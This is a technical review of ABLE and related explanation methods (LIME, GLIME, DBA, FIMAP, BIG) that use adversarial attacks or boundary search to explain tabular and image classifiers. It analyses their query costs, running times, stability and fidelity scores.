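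FGSM is the most stable version of ABLE on average, but GLIME was more stable than FGSM on 11 of the 18 target models, less stable on six, and tied on one. Khadka and colleagues count ABLE as best in 12 of 18 cases, with eight outright wins and four ties, again using the best of its four versions for each model.

Nor does the same Jaccard index mean the same thing on every dataset. Car Evaluation has only six features, so a top-five list leaves out just one. Two random lists leave out the same feature one time in six, for an index of 1. Otherwise they share four features out of six, for an index of 0.667. The average is

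1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 0.72

The index can never fall below 0.667 on Car Evaluation, however unstable the method. Two random lists would average 0.23 on Adult Income, which has 14 features, between 0.10 and 0.14 on Breast Cancer, Credit Default and Mushroom, and 0.05 on Covertype, which has 54 features. An average over all six datasets therefore combines scores on very different scales. A list of the top two features would have been a better test on Car Evaluation.

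Some individual scores appear to rest on few comparisons. The value 0.833 occurs six times among ABLE's 72 stability scores, three of them with etDF. This is the average when half the comparisons give identical lists and the other half differ by one feature. Several other scores also match averages of a handful of comparisons, such as 0.714 and 0.778 for PGD on Covertype. With 100 inputs and 10 seeds, each score should average 1,000 comparisons, and averages over so many would rarely coincide like this. Some attacks or inputs may have dropped out, but Khadka and colleagues report no failures.

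FGSM's perfect stability scores on two of the three Covertype models are some evidence against the earlier prediction that its pairs give the surrogate nearly equal weights. If the weights were nearly equal, small disturbances should change which features rank in the top five. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a program that breaks exact ties by column order would also return the same five features every time.

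CALIME's very low stability contrasts with the results of Cinquini and Guidotti, who introduced the method and found it more stable than LIME when more than four features were involved. They compared the explanation of each input with those of its five nearest neighbours in the data, dividing the distance between the two explanations by the distance between the two inputs. They then averaged the results, so a lower value means greater stability. Halving all of a method's coefficients would halve this measure but leave the Jaccard index unchanged, so the two measures can rank the same pair of methods in opposite order.

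### A fairer comparison

No independent replication or published critique of ABLE seems to have appeared by October 2026. There has been little time for either, since Khadka and colleagues posted the paper in November 2025 and the conference took place in August 2026. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos leave ABLE out of the table of LIME variants in their March 2026 paper.

A replication would need to test all the methods on the same points, and any choice of points would favor some methods over others. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends a metric that matches the stated objective of the explanation. ABLE's objective is to describe the stretch of boundary nearest to the input. A suitable test would locate that stretch independently, for example with a long HopSkipJump run, then scatter points on both sides of it and count how often each surrogate predicts the target model's label. This test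 uses only labels, so ABLE's lack of steepness information would not lower its score.

LIME would probably do badly on such a test whenever the target model is nonlinear between the input and the boundary. It might well do best on a second set of points, close to the input, if the methods were scored on probabilities.

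## What the attacks cost and what the cost buys

ABLE takes 0.12 to 4.1 seconds to explain one prediction, depending on the attack and the target model. Khadka and colleagues timed each method from drawing the first sample to fitting the surrogate, on a machine with a 2.10 GHz multi-core processor and 32 GB of memory. The table shows these times in seconds per explanation for the three network types, with the average fidelity repeated for comparison.

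| Method | MLP | TabNet | TabTransformer | Average fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.111 | 0.210 | 0.120 | 0.502 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.121 | 0.480 | 0.163 | 0.880 |
| GLIME | 0.153 | 0.249 | 0.157 | 0.502 |
| US-LIME | 0.163 | 0.420 | 0.147 | 0.516 |
| ABLE with etDF | 0.416 | 1.432 | 0.602 | 0.898 |
| ABLE with PGD | 1.367 | 3.781 | 2.831 | 0.906 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 2.124 | 4.140 | 2.441 | 0.831 |
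| CALIME | 52.345 | 52.509 | 64.785 | 0.612 |

PGD takes about 11 times as long as FGSM on the MLPs, 8 times on TabNet and 17 times on TabTransformer, but its average R² is only 0.026 higher. etDF's average R² is 0.018 higher than FGSM's, and it takes three to four times as long as FGSM. On TabNet, etDF has slightly higher fidelity than PGD and takes less than half as long. It is unclear which points these scores refer to, so such small differences are a weak reason to choose PGD.

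HopSkipJump takes the longest on two of the three network types and has the lowest fidelity of the four attacks. In return for the extra time, it needs access only to the model's predicted labels. Khadka and colleagues write that PGD is the slowest variant, but in the next sentence they write that HopSkipJump is slower than PGD. In their timings, PGD is the slowest only on TabTransformer.

Most of CALIME's running time goes to causal discovery. This step depends on the reference data and not on the input, so someone who explains many predictions could run it once and reuse the result. CALIME would then take less time per prediction than the table shows.

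All these methods except perhaps CALIME are fast enough to explain a decision about a single loan applicant. Explaining 10,000 decisions by an MLP would take about 20 minutes with FGSM, 3.8 hours with PGD and 5.9 hours with HopSkipJump.

### How many queries FGSM needs

ABLE with FGSM trains its surrogate on 300 points, two for each of the 150 starting points. Producing those points takes more than 300 evaluations of the target model, although Khadka and colleagues say that the method needs only 300 queries, compared with the 5,000 points that LIME and GLIME typically use.

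To compute a gradient, the software evaluates the model once (one query) and then works backwards through its layers. This backward pass usually takes about as much computation as one or two more queries. An efficient program would need three queries for each starting point: one for the starting point's label and gradient, one for the forward point's label and gradient, and one for the reverse point's label. There are 151 starting points, including the input itself, so the minimum is 453 queries and 302 backward passes.

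A program that calls a library for each step needs more computation. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation, FGSM uses the model's own predictions as labels if the user supplies none, which adds a query to every attempt. If the perturbation budget is too small, the program has to repeat the label query, the gradient computation and the check.

| How the program runs FGSM | Queries | Backward passes |
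|---|---|---|
| Claimed figure | 300 | not counted |
| Efficient program, no failed attempts | 453 | 302 |
| Separate library calls, no failed attempts | 1,057 | 302 |
| Separate library calls, two failed budgets per starting point | 1,963 | 604 |

The last row is the earlier three-feature example, in which the forward attack failed at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. LIME needs about 2.5 times as many queries as FGSM there, instead of nearly 17 times as many. If the boundary is far enough away that the forward attack needs a budget of 1.2, FGSM's total passes 5,000 queries.

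LIME uses 5,000 points by default but can use fewer. GLIME's explanations of images stabilised within 200 to 400 samples. Khadka and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal numbers of queries, so the benchmark does not show which method makes better use of each query.

They recommend FGSM when querying the target model is expensive. Queries are often expensive because another company runs the model and charges for each answer, but such an interface rarely returns the gradients FGSM needs. The recommendation makes more sense for a large model on the user's own hardware.

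### Why 5,000 queries can be fast

LIME ran about 5,000 queries in 0.111 seconds on the MLPs, while FGSM took 0.121 seconds for far fewer. LIME generates all its points before querying the target model, so the model can process them in a few large batches, with one matrix multiplication per layer for each batch. An attack needs the result for each point before it can generate the next.

Attacks can still process several starting points at once. The library's FGSM handles 32 at a time by default, so 151 starting points fit into five batches. PGD runs up to 100 steps by default, so it could need 30,200 gradient computations for one explanation. If it processed the starting points one at a time, the reported 1.367 seconds would leave 45 microseconds for each computation, which is implausibly short for this kind of software. PGD probably used batches, far fewer steps, or both.

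Running time and number of queries are therefore separate measures of an attack. Running time matters most to someone who has the model on their own computer, and the number of queries matters most to someone who pays for each answer.

### How HopSkipJump could finish in two seconds

With the published schedule, each HopSkipJump attack makes about 24,000 queries over 50 iterations. ABLE runs 302 attacks for each explanation, one forward and one reverse for each starting point, or about 7.2 million queries. To finish in 2.124 seconds, the MLP would have to process 3.4 million queries a second.

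Two open-source implementations make this look even less likely. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* is written for tabular data, and HEART (2024) extends the library that Khadka and colleagues used. Both default to 50 iterations and attack one starting point at a time. HEART evaluates probes in batches of 64, so the 302 attacks would need about 113,000 batches, or one every 19 microseconds.

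Reducing the number of probes would not be enough. With 14 features, each iteration also needs about nine bisection queries, each dependent on the previous answer, and then at least one query to check a step. Fifty iterations therefore take at least 500 consecutive queries per attack, or 151,000 per explanation. Cutting the probes to 10 per iteration, as an example in HEART's documentation does, would lower the total to about 300,000 queries but would not reduce the consecutive ones.

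The reported time allows about 7 milliseconds per attack. If one call to a small network takes a tenth of a millisecond, that is enough for four or five iterations. This is a rough estimate, and running several attacks in parallel would allow more. Five iterations take about 900 queries per attack, or 270,000 per explanation, which is still 54 times as many as LIME uses.

The small number of iterations might also partly explain why HopSkipJump has the lowest fidelity of the four. On images, the attack was still far from the nearest boundary point after 1,000 queries. A longer attack with the same label-only access might score higher.

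Even the short version is slow for a remote model. At 1,800 requests a minute, the limit mentioned earlier for Google's image recognition interface, 270,000 queries would take two and a half hours and 7.2 million would take 2.8 days. LIME's 5,000 queries would take under three minutes, if the interface returns probabilities.

Setting a limit on evaluations does not necessarily solve the problem. Chen and colleagues warn that the limit in their code applies to the probes in each iteration, not to the whole attack. HEART's default limit of 10,000 has no effect in a 50-iteration attack because the last iteration uses only 707 probes. HEART also counts the total queries for each input, and publishing that count would have shown how many queries ABLE's HopSkipJump version uses.

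### Failed attacks and wide pairs

The code also shows two ways HopSkipJump can produce poor pairs. It starts by drawing up to 100 random points to find one in another class. If it finds none, it returns the starting point unchanged. Holistic AI's version draws these points between the lowest and highest feature values in the data the user passes in, and HEART does the same if the user has not set a range.

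If the user passes in only the starting points around (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) from the three-feature example, with a noise radius of 0.2, every random point has all its features between 0.2 and 0.7. Each point's score is then at least 4.1 × 0.2 = 0.82, so none can cross the boundary, and every forward attack fails. The user should set a wider range and check that the label has changed.

Both programs also end with a step into the other class, whereas the published algorithm ends with a bisection. If the estimated normal is accurate, the last step after five iterations is 45% of the distance to the boundary. In the three-feature example, the forward point would end up 0.28 past the boundary and the reverse point 0.12 past it on the other side, so the pair would be about 0.40 wide. After 50 iterations, it would still be 0.10 wide. If ABLE's experiments used the same loop, narrow pairs are an unlikely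 explanation for HopSkipJump's low score, though this report raised that possibility earlier.

### Bisection and shared boundary points

Bisection would narrow these pairs quickly. If it also replaced FGSM's reverse attack, each starting point would need one query for its label and gradient, one to check the forward point, and seven for the halvings. The total would be 1,359 queries and 151 backward passes if the first budget succeeds. That is three times as many queries as the efficient FGSM program above but half as many backward passes, and the pairs would be much narrower. All 151 midpoints can go into one batch at each halving, so the seven halvings take little time.

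Another way to avoid failed perturbation budgets is to use an attack that measures the distance to the decision boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) proposes a white-box attack that looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation in a single run. Croce and Hein report that the attack performs as well as or better than the leading attacks of the time. Khadka and colleagues did not try this attack in ABLE.

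When only the model's labels are available, the simplest method is a binary search along a fixed line. Foolbox has an attack that does this by lowering an image's contrast, with 15 search steps by default. For a rejected loan applicant, the line could run to any applicant the model approves. The search finds a boundary crossing in very few queries, but the crossing may be far from the part of the boundary nearest to the applicant.

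HopSkipJump can make better use of a known boundary point. Both programs accept a point from another class as the start of an attack, which saves the random search, and HEART can also resume an earlier attack. But the largest saving would come from running the attack only once for each explanation:

1. Run HopSkipJump from the input itself to find a nearby boundary point.
2. From each of the 151 starting points, draw a line in the same direction, half as long again as the distance from the input to that boundary point.
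3. Check the labels at both ends of each line and bisect it.

In the three-feature example, every line crosses the boundary, because the extra length is 0.31 and the noise moves the starting points by at most 0.2. With eight halvings, each line takes ten queries. Including the initial attack, the total with five iterations is about 2,400 queries, compared with 270,000 for 302 separate attacks. With 50 iterations, the totals are about 26,000 and 7.2 million.

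This design appears to be untested, and if the single attack ends at the wrong part of the boundary, all the pairs will be there too. With separate attacks, the user can at least notice a problem when the attacks end in different places.

### FIMAP

*FIMAP* (Feature Importance by Minimal Adversarial Perturbation; Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to output a small perturbation that changes the predicted class. After training, each new explanation takes one pass through that network instead of a separate attack.

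The method first trains a stand-in network to imitate the target model's labels on a dataset. It then freezes the stand-in and trains a second network to produce a perturbation to add to each input. The loss is high when the perturbation is large or doesn't change the stand-in's label. Gradients pass only through the stand-in, so the target model can be a random forest, and the method needs only its labels on the training data.

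If the boundary is flat and training succeeds, the perturbation points along the boundary normal, and its components serve as the explanation. The perturbation points away from the predicted class, so the reader has to reverse its signs to compare it with LIME's coefficients.

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues tested FIMAP on a random forest with 200 trees, trained on half-moons data. The stand-in model agreed with the forest on 98.1% of the test points, and the perturbations succeeded for 97.7%. Across 2,000 inputs, the average cosine similarity between FIMAP's and LIME's explanations was 0.936, where 1 means the same direction.

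That agreement is weak evidence that FIMAP found the local normals. Laugel and colleagues found that LIME described the global boundary on similar data, so a method that closely agrees with LIME may share this error. Measuring the angle to the forest's own boundary near each point would have been a better test.

LIME took 214 seconds for the 2,000 explanations, or 0.107 seconds each, close to its time in the ABLE benchmark. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.0132 seconds to produce all 2,000. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues describe FIMAP as an order of magnitude faster, or five orders of magnitude faster excluding constant overheads. By their timings, it is 4 times as fast with training included and about 16,000 times as fast, or four orders of magnitude, without it. FIMAP's total time equals LIME's at about 500 explanations and is a tenth of LIME's at about 5,000. These figures come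 from data with only two features, and training on larger datasets may take longer.

FIMAP also handles categorical features. For each one, the network outputs a probability for every possible value and samples a value accordingly, using a smooth approximation during training so gradients can pass through. A penalty discourages changing too many categories. On part of the Adult Income data, the stand-in's accuracy was 88.2% and the perturbations succeeded for 85.3% of test records. One perturbation turned a low-income prediction into a high-income one by changing a man's race from Black to White, raising his age from 36 to 40.5 and adding 2.7 hours to his working week.

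How important race looks relative to age in such an explanation depends partly on the penalties the user sets. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues used a penalty of 2.0 for changing a category and 0.1 for moving a numerical feature. They found that they needed a gap of about this size to stop the network from changing too many categories, and they acknowledge that how to compare the two kinds of change is an open question.

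An error in either network can spoil the explanation, but one query to the target model shows whether the perturbation changes the label. If it does, bisection can find where it crosses the decision boundary. FIMAP could also supply the forward points for ABLE's 151 starting points. With bisection, this would take about 1,400 queries per explanation and would not require access to the target model's gradients.

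### Choosing an attack

The suggestions below are inferences from the query counts and the flat-boundary calculations, and no published experiment has compared them. They assume 14 features, two classes, 151 starting points and, for DeepFool, three to ten steps per attack.

| Access to the target model | Queries per explanation | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1,000 to 3,000 | DeepFool in both directions |
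| Gradients, but backward passes are slow | about 1,400 | FGSM once per starting point, then bisection |
| Probabilities, no gradients | several hundred to 5,000 | GLIME or LIME sampling around the input, unless the model bends before the boundary |
| Labels only | about 2,400 | One HopSkipJump attack with 5 iterations, then bisection along parallel lines |
| Labels only | about 26,000 | The same with 50 iterations |
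| Labels only, thousands of explanations of one model | about 1,400, plus one per training record at the start | FIMAP, then bisection |

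## Experiments that test the ingredients separately

ABLE makes several changes to LIME at once. It moves the sample to the decision boundary, uses adversarial attacks to get there, and fits the surrogate to labels instead of probabilities. Any of these changes could account for its higher scores in the benchmark. Other researchers have made some of them separately, often without an attack.

### Random search for the boundary

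In 2018, Laugel and colleagues moved the sample to the decision boundary, which they found using only random search. Their method, Local Surrogate, uses growing spheres, the expanding-sphere search described earlier, to find a nearby point of another class. It then draws points uniformly from a ball around that point, labels them with the target model and fits the surrogate to the labels.

They explained random forests trained on half-moons data and four UCI datasets. For comparison, they ran LIME with its default kernel width and with a smaller width tuned for each dataset. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

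| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit Default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On half-moons, tuning the kernel width produces nearly all of the improvement. On the four UCI datasets, tuning helps little, and Local Surrogate outperforms the tuned version by 0.09 to 0.15. The tuning may have been incomplete, though, since the tuned width did worse than the default on Tennis.

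The test points came from a small ball around the input, with a radius of 5% of the distance from the input to the farthest record. An AUC can only be computed if both classes occur among the test points, so the ball has to reach the boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a ball can be too small for this, but they do not explain how they scored such inputs. If they left them out, the table covers only inputs that were already close to the boundary, where sampling around the input and sampling around the boundary are nearly the same. It would then be less impressive that Local Surrogate did best near the input even though it samples around the boundary.

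Even so, the experiment shows that moving the sample to the boundary can help without gradients or an attack from the security literature. Growing spheres is close to a label-only attack, since it searches for a nearby point of another class. Unlike HopSkipJump, it does not use labels from earlier queries to choose a direction.

That becomes a problem as the number of features grows. If the search draws 1,000 points at each radius and the boundary is flat, then by a rough calculation it first crosses the boundary at about 1.4 times the shortest distance with 14 features, and at about 2.5 times with 54. The sample is then centred well away from the boundary point nearest to the input. This tilts the surrogate if the boundary is curved, but does no harm if it is flat.

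### Bisection towards real examples

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues object in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) that sampling a sphere densely is hopeless in more than a few dimensions. This objection applies less to the fitting step than to the search, because a linear surrogate has only one coefficient per feature and doesn't need a dense sample.

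Their own method, decision boundary approximation (DBA), looks for the boundary along lines to real examples, which is meant to keep the search among realistic inputs. For tabular data, it works as follows.

1. Take the k training records of the other class that are nearest to the input.
2. Bisect the line from the input to each record, and keep the boundary point closest to the input.
3. For every feature, make two copies of that boundary point, one with the feature raised by an amount α and one with it lowered by α. Draw sample points as random weighted averages of all these copies.
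4. Label the sample points with the target model and fit a logistic regression without a penalty.

The amount α is r times the distance between the input and the boundary point. DBA tries a range of values for r and keeps the one whose explanation gives the shortest route to the boundary.

They generated flowers from five numbers (petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width and colour) and assigned them to two classes with a rule made of two flat boundaries. The main advantage of this evaluation is that the explanations can be compared with the boundaries' true normals. In one version, the methods explained the rule itself from the five numbers, and in the other, they explained a neural network that classified pictures of the flowers.

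The table gives the cosine between each explanation and a true normal, averaged over 50 flowers. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction. For some flowers, crossing the nearest plane does not change the class, so the last column uses whichever plane's normal matches the explanation better.

| Method and version | Nearest plane | Better-matching plane |
|---|---|---|
| DBA, five numbers | 0.906 | 0.998 |
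| LIME, five numbers | 0.665 | 0.773 |
| DBA, pictures | 0.858 | 0.925 |
| LIME, pictures | 0.570 | 0.719 |

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4 degrees, and 0.773 to 39 degrees. In the picture version, Vlassopoulos and colleagues encoded the pictures the same way for both methods. But they changed the fitting step as well as the search and sampling. LIME's surrogate was a weighted linear regression on probabilities, while DBA's was a logistic regression on labels.

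The two methods also had unequal query budgets. With the published settings (k = 1,000, 500 sample points and 28 values of r), DBA needs 14,000 queries for the samples. The line searches add about 7,000 if each takes seven halvings. LIME used 500 samples in the five-number version. LIME also sampled across all the training data with a wide kernel. The experiment does not include narrow sampling around the input, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from sampling near the boundary and how much from sampling near the input.

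On real data, where the true normals are unknown, they measured how far the input must move in the direction of the explanation before the class changes. They added MAPLE, which fits a linear model to training records that a random forest treats as similar to the input.

| Dataset | DBA | LIME | MAPLE | LIME never crossed | MAPLE never crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0% | 10.1% |
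| Breast Cancer | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.68 | 2.2% | 29.3% |
| Arrhythmia | 1.03 | 2.92 | 8.92 | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Accent Recognition | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0% | 0% |

DBA has the shortest distance everywhere and always crosses the boundary. But it sets r by minimising this same distance, which gives it an advantage over the other methods on this test. The flower experiment is better evidence because DBA does not use the true normals.

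A small difference in distance can also correspond to a large difference in direction. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a direction at an angle θ to the normal is the shortest distance divided by cos θ. On Abalone, LIME's distance is only 15% longer than DBA's, but if DBA's direction were exact, LIME's would be off by 30 degrees.

A surrogate can have a high fidelity score, fitting the probabilities near an input very well, and still point in a poor direction for changing the decision. On Arrhythmia, MAPLE's R² was 0.947, far above LIME's 0.611, yet its explanations had to be followed three times as far to reach the boundary.

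### Selecting uncertain points

US-LIME (Saadatfar et al., 2024) uses uncertainty sampling, the "US" in its name, to favour points near the decision boundary without searching for the boundary or attacking the model. With two classes, the points where the target model is least certain have probabilities near 0.5 and so lie close to the boundary. According to *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, the method filters its sample in two steps to emphasise points near both the boundary and the input.

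Filtering can only select from points that random noise has produced. For the three-feature linear classifier from the earlier sections, points with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 lie less than 0.13 from the boundary. Only about 36 of 5,000 noisy copies of the input fall in this band with σ = 0.2, and about 480 with σ = 0.5. The target model has to evaluate all 5,000 in both cases.

In the ABLE benchmark, US-LIME's fidelity was hardly higher than LIME's. But the methods were scored on different test points, so we can't conclude from this that emphasising uncertain points achieves little on its own.

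### Counterfactual examples as a picture of the boundary

A counterfactual explanation gives an example instead of a list of weights. For the loan applicant, it might be the same person with a higher income, whom the bank would have approved. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) introduced DiCE, which produces several such examples at once. It uses gradient descent to find points that the model assigns to the desired class and that are close to the input but different from one another. Apart from the requirement that the points differ from one another, this is much like a white-box adversarial attack.

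They also tested how well the examples convey the local boundary. As a stand-in for how a person might generalise from the examples, they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the input and up to ten counterfactuals. This classifier gives each new point the class of the closest example. They then drew 1,000 test points at each of three distances from the input and compared the classifier with LIME's linear model on these points.

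The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of points assigned to the desired class that belong there) and recall (the share of points belonging there that were found). On Adult Income, with four counterfactuals and the smallest test region, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.44 and LIME 0.19. The classifier also scored higher than LIME in most other settings. One exception was on LendingClub, a dataset of peer-to-peer loans, where it scored lower than LIME with ten counterfactuals and the smallest region because its recall was low.

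The test regions are less local than their distance limits suggest, because Mothilal and colleagues applied those limits only to numerical features and drew categorical features uniformly from all their possible values. Six of the eight features in their version of Adult Income are categorical, so a "nearby" test person could differ from the applicant in race, occupation and education at once.

The comparison also changes both the surrogate and the sample. A nearest-neighbour classifier makes a systematic error because it places the boundary halfway between the input and a counterfactual. If the counterfactual is only just across the real boundary, the classifier mislabels about half of the path to it. DiCE's loss function reduces this error by pushing examples somewhat past the boundary. An adversarial pair would avoid most of the error, since the halfway point between its two points is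 close to the boundary.

Diversity, the main novelty of DiCE, made little difference to F1 except on LendingClub. Having any examples of the other class seems to have mattered more than having varied ones. Although the number of examples is small, the search for them can still take a lot of compute, up to 5,000 gradient steps.

### Better sampling around the input

Improving local explanations does not necessarily require searching for the decision boundary. In December 2025, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* introduced HF-LIME, which samples points from a ball around the input and fits a nonlinear surrogate. The surrogate adds up terms such as max(0, income − 50), which is zero up to an income of 50 and then rises linearly. These terms let the surrogate bend at chosen values while remaining readable.

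The experiment separates the effect of sampling from that of the surrogate more cleanly than most, because it includes LEMON, a 2023 method that uses the same ball sampling as HF-LIME but with a linear surrogate. LEMON's average error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's, so better sampling reduced the error more than the nonlinear surrogate did. For a random forest on Diabetes data with the narrowest kernel, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME.

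The test favours LEMON and HF-LIME because its points come from the same distribution as their training samples, while LIME trains on points spread over the whole dataset. For a neural network on Breast Cancer at the default kernel width, LIME's error was 0.985, even though always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. With the 32 features used and a width of 4.2, most points drawn from such a kernel are about 24 units from the input. If the features were standardised, these points are far outside LIME's own sample, so its linear model was extrapolating. HF-LIME's error was 0.287, slightly worse than LEMON's 0.228.

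HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all terms that involve a feature into one number, but its description does not specify how. A straight-line effect can appear as two terms, one with coefficient 1 above the bend and one with −1 below it. Adding these coefficients would give the feature zero importance even though its effect is constant and positive.

### Where to centre a local explanation

These methods are based on different views of what a local explanation should describe. LIME, GLIME and HF-LIME are meant to match the model's behaviour near the input, while the methods from Laugel and colleagues, Vlassopoulos and colleagues, and Khadka and colleagues are meant to describe the boundary that determines the input's class.

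Vlassopoulos and colleagues make the fullest case for explaining the decision boundary rather than the predicted probabilities. Developers usually train classifiers to predict the right class, so the probabilities may be badly calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 70% probability do not happen 70% of the time. People are also affected by the decision rather than the probability. An applicant refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have lowered the predicted risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would like to know what would have led to an approval.

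The case for centring an explanation on the input is strongest when someone uses the probability itself, as a doctor does when ranking patients by risk. Similarly, if a bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, an applicant can benefit from a drop in risk from 0.02 to 0.01, although both values are far from the threshold for refusal. The boundary also depends on a threshold that the bank can change without changing the model. If the bank raises the required probability of repayment from 0.5 to 0.6, an explanation centred on the boundary may change, while one centred on the input stays the same.

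The choice can matter a great deal. Vlassopoulos and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 features from a heart disease dataset and used DBA and LIME to explain its prediction for one patient. The explanations mostly agreed, but DBA gave the number of major blood vessels a large positive weight, while LIME gave it a large negative one. The researchers attribute this disagreement to the methods' different goals.

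The apparent conflict between the two goals may instead come from LIME's settings. LIME used a kernel width of 2.5 standard deviations and sampled across the whole dataset, so its coefficients were an average over a wide region and not the slope at the patient. A narrow regression, or the slope of the classifier at that point, would have shown whether the goals really conflict. Averaged over the dataset, the distances to the boundary in the two methods' directions were much closer to each other, at 1.18 for DBA and 1.30 for LIME.

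Sampling near the boundary instead of around the input sometimes makes little difference. In an experiment on photographs of celebrities, moving along DBA's direction reached the boundary at a distance of 2.0, compared with 2.1 for LIME's. Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that the network's probabilities changed roughly perpendicular to the boundary there. When this happens, a regression around the input finds the boundary normal without a search for the boundary.

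It therefore makes sense to centre the surrogate on the boundary when the question is "What would change this decision?" and on the input when the question is "What is driving this risk score?" Where both questions matter, software could fit one surrogate at each place and report the angle between them. If the angle is small, the user can ignore the choice of centre for that input.

### Gradients at the boundary

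In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) used attacks to find the boundary but fitted no surrogate. A saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score at the input. Their boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the same gradient at the closest adversarial example. To find that example, they ran three attacks, including PGD, and kept the closest result.

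They also proved a bound on how far apart the two gradients can be. Let g(x) be the gradient at the input x, and x′ the nearest boundary point. Suppose that, within a region around x that contains x′, moving a distance t from x changes the gradient by at most λt. Then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

where n is the normal at x′. For a linear model, λ is zero and the two are identical. The input and boundary explanations can therefore differ much only if the gradient changes quickly or the boundary is far away.

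The bound is no help in the earlier example of a model that bends before the boundary. The model's score was the smaller of 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃ and x₃ + 1. Its gradient is (0, 0, 1) at the input and (3, 1, 0.1) at the nearest boundary point, 0.616 away. For the bound to hold between these two points, λ has to be at least 5.3, and a λ that large allows gradients as different as these.

For one-layer networks, Wang and colleagues prove that smoothing the model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ shrinks the difference between its gradient and the boundary normal roughly in proportion to 1/σ. SmoothGrad and a regression on noisy copies both estimate the smoothed model's gradient, so under these conditions either method can use random noise to approximate the boundary normal without an attack.

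They report that the saliency map and BSM are much more alike in networks trained on adversarial examples to make them robust. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two maps fell from 8.48 in a standard network to 0.41 in the robust network whose maps were most alike. Part of the drop may come from the robust network having smaller gradients overall, unless they rescaled the maps first. Measuring the angle between the maps would avoid this problem.

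### Why the path version scored better

A single boundary point captures only one piece of the boundary, so Wang and colleagues also combined gradients along a path. Integrated gradients, an existing method, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. It then multiplies each component of the average by how much that feature changed between the baseline and the input. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) uses the nearest adversarial example as the baseline.

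These methods were tested on 1,500 ImageNet pictures in which people had drawn a box around the main object. The table shows four scores for a standard ResNet50 network, and higher is better for each. Overlap measures how well the pixels with positive importance coincide with the box. Share is the proportion of the total importance inside the box, and positive is the proportion of positive values there. Concentration is higher when the importance is less spread out.

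| Method | Overlap | Share | Positive | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.92 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 4.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.97 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 4.01 |
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 4.35 |

The saliency map and BSM differ only in the point at which they take the gradient, so comparing them isolates the effect of moving that point to the boundary. The move did not improve these scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary is not enough to capture the relevant features.

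Another possible reason is that BSM is defined using the gradient of the original class's score alone. In a network with many classes, the boundary normal is the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores, so BSM is not exactly the normal. Using the gradient of that difference would better test the idea behind ABLE.

BIG did much better than BSM, but besides averaging gradients along a path, it multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the adversarial example. In the three-feature linear classifier, the smallest perturbation is proportional to the weights (3, 1, 0.1), so the multiplication makes the attributions proportional to the squared weights. The attributions are 1.75, 0.195 and 0.002, in a ratio of 900 to 100 to 1 instead of 30 to 10 to 1. They are also all positive, whatever the signs of the weights.

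This might explain much of BIG's lead in the last two columns. Squaring makes an explanation more concentrated, and matching signs produce positive values. Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of baseline may contribute to these two scores. The experiment lacks a control that multiplies an ordinary saliency map by the same adversarial perturbation. If that control scored as well as BIG, the path would have added little.

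BIG's results are more modest on overlap and share, which the signs affect less directly. In the standard network, SmoothGrad, which needs no attack, had a slightly higher share than BIG. In the robust network, BIG had the highest share, at 0.74, compared with 0.65 for integrated gradients.

The boxes are also an imperfect standard, because an explanation should show what the network used, and the boxes only mark where people see the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many boxes are too large or miss relevant objects.

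### Following the attack's own path

Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which Pan, Li and Zhu introduced in 2021, adds up gradients along the path that PGD takes to another class, so it needs no baseline. Wang and colleagues object that this path is very irregular and does not reliably end at a close adversarial example. They also point out that AGI can give different importance to two features that play the same role in the model. In their tests, AGI was only slightly better than the saliency map on the standard network but much closer to BIG on the robust one.

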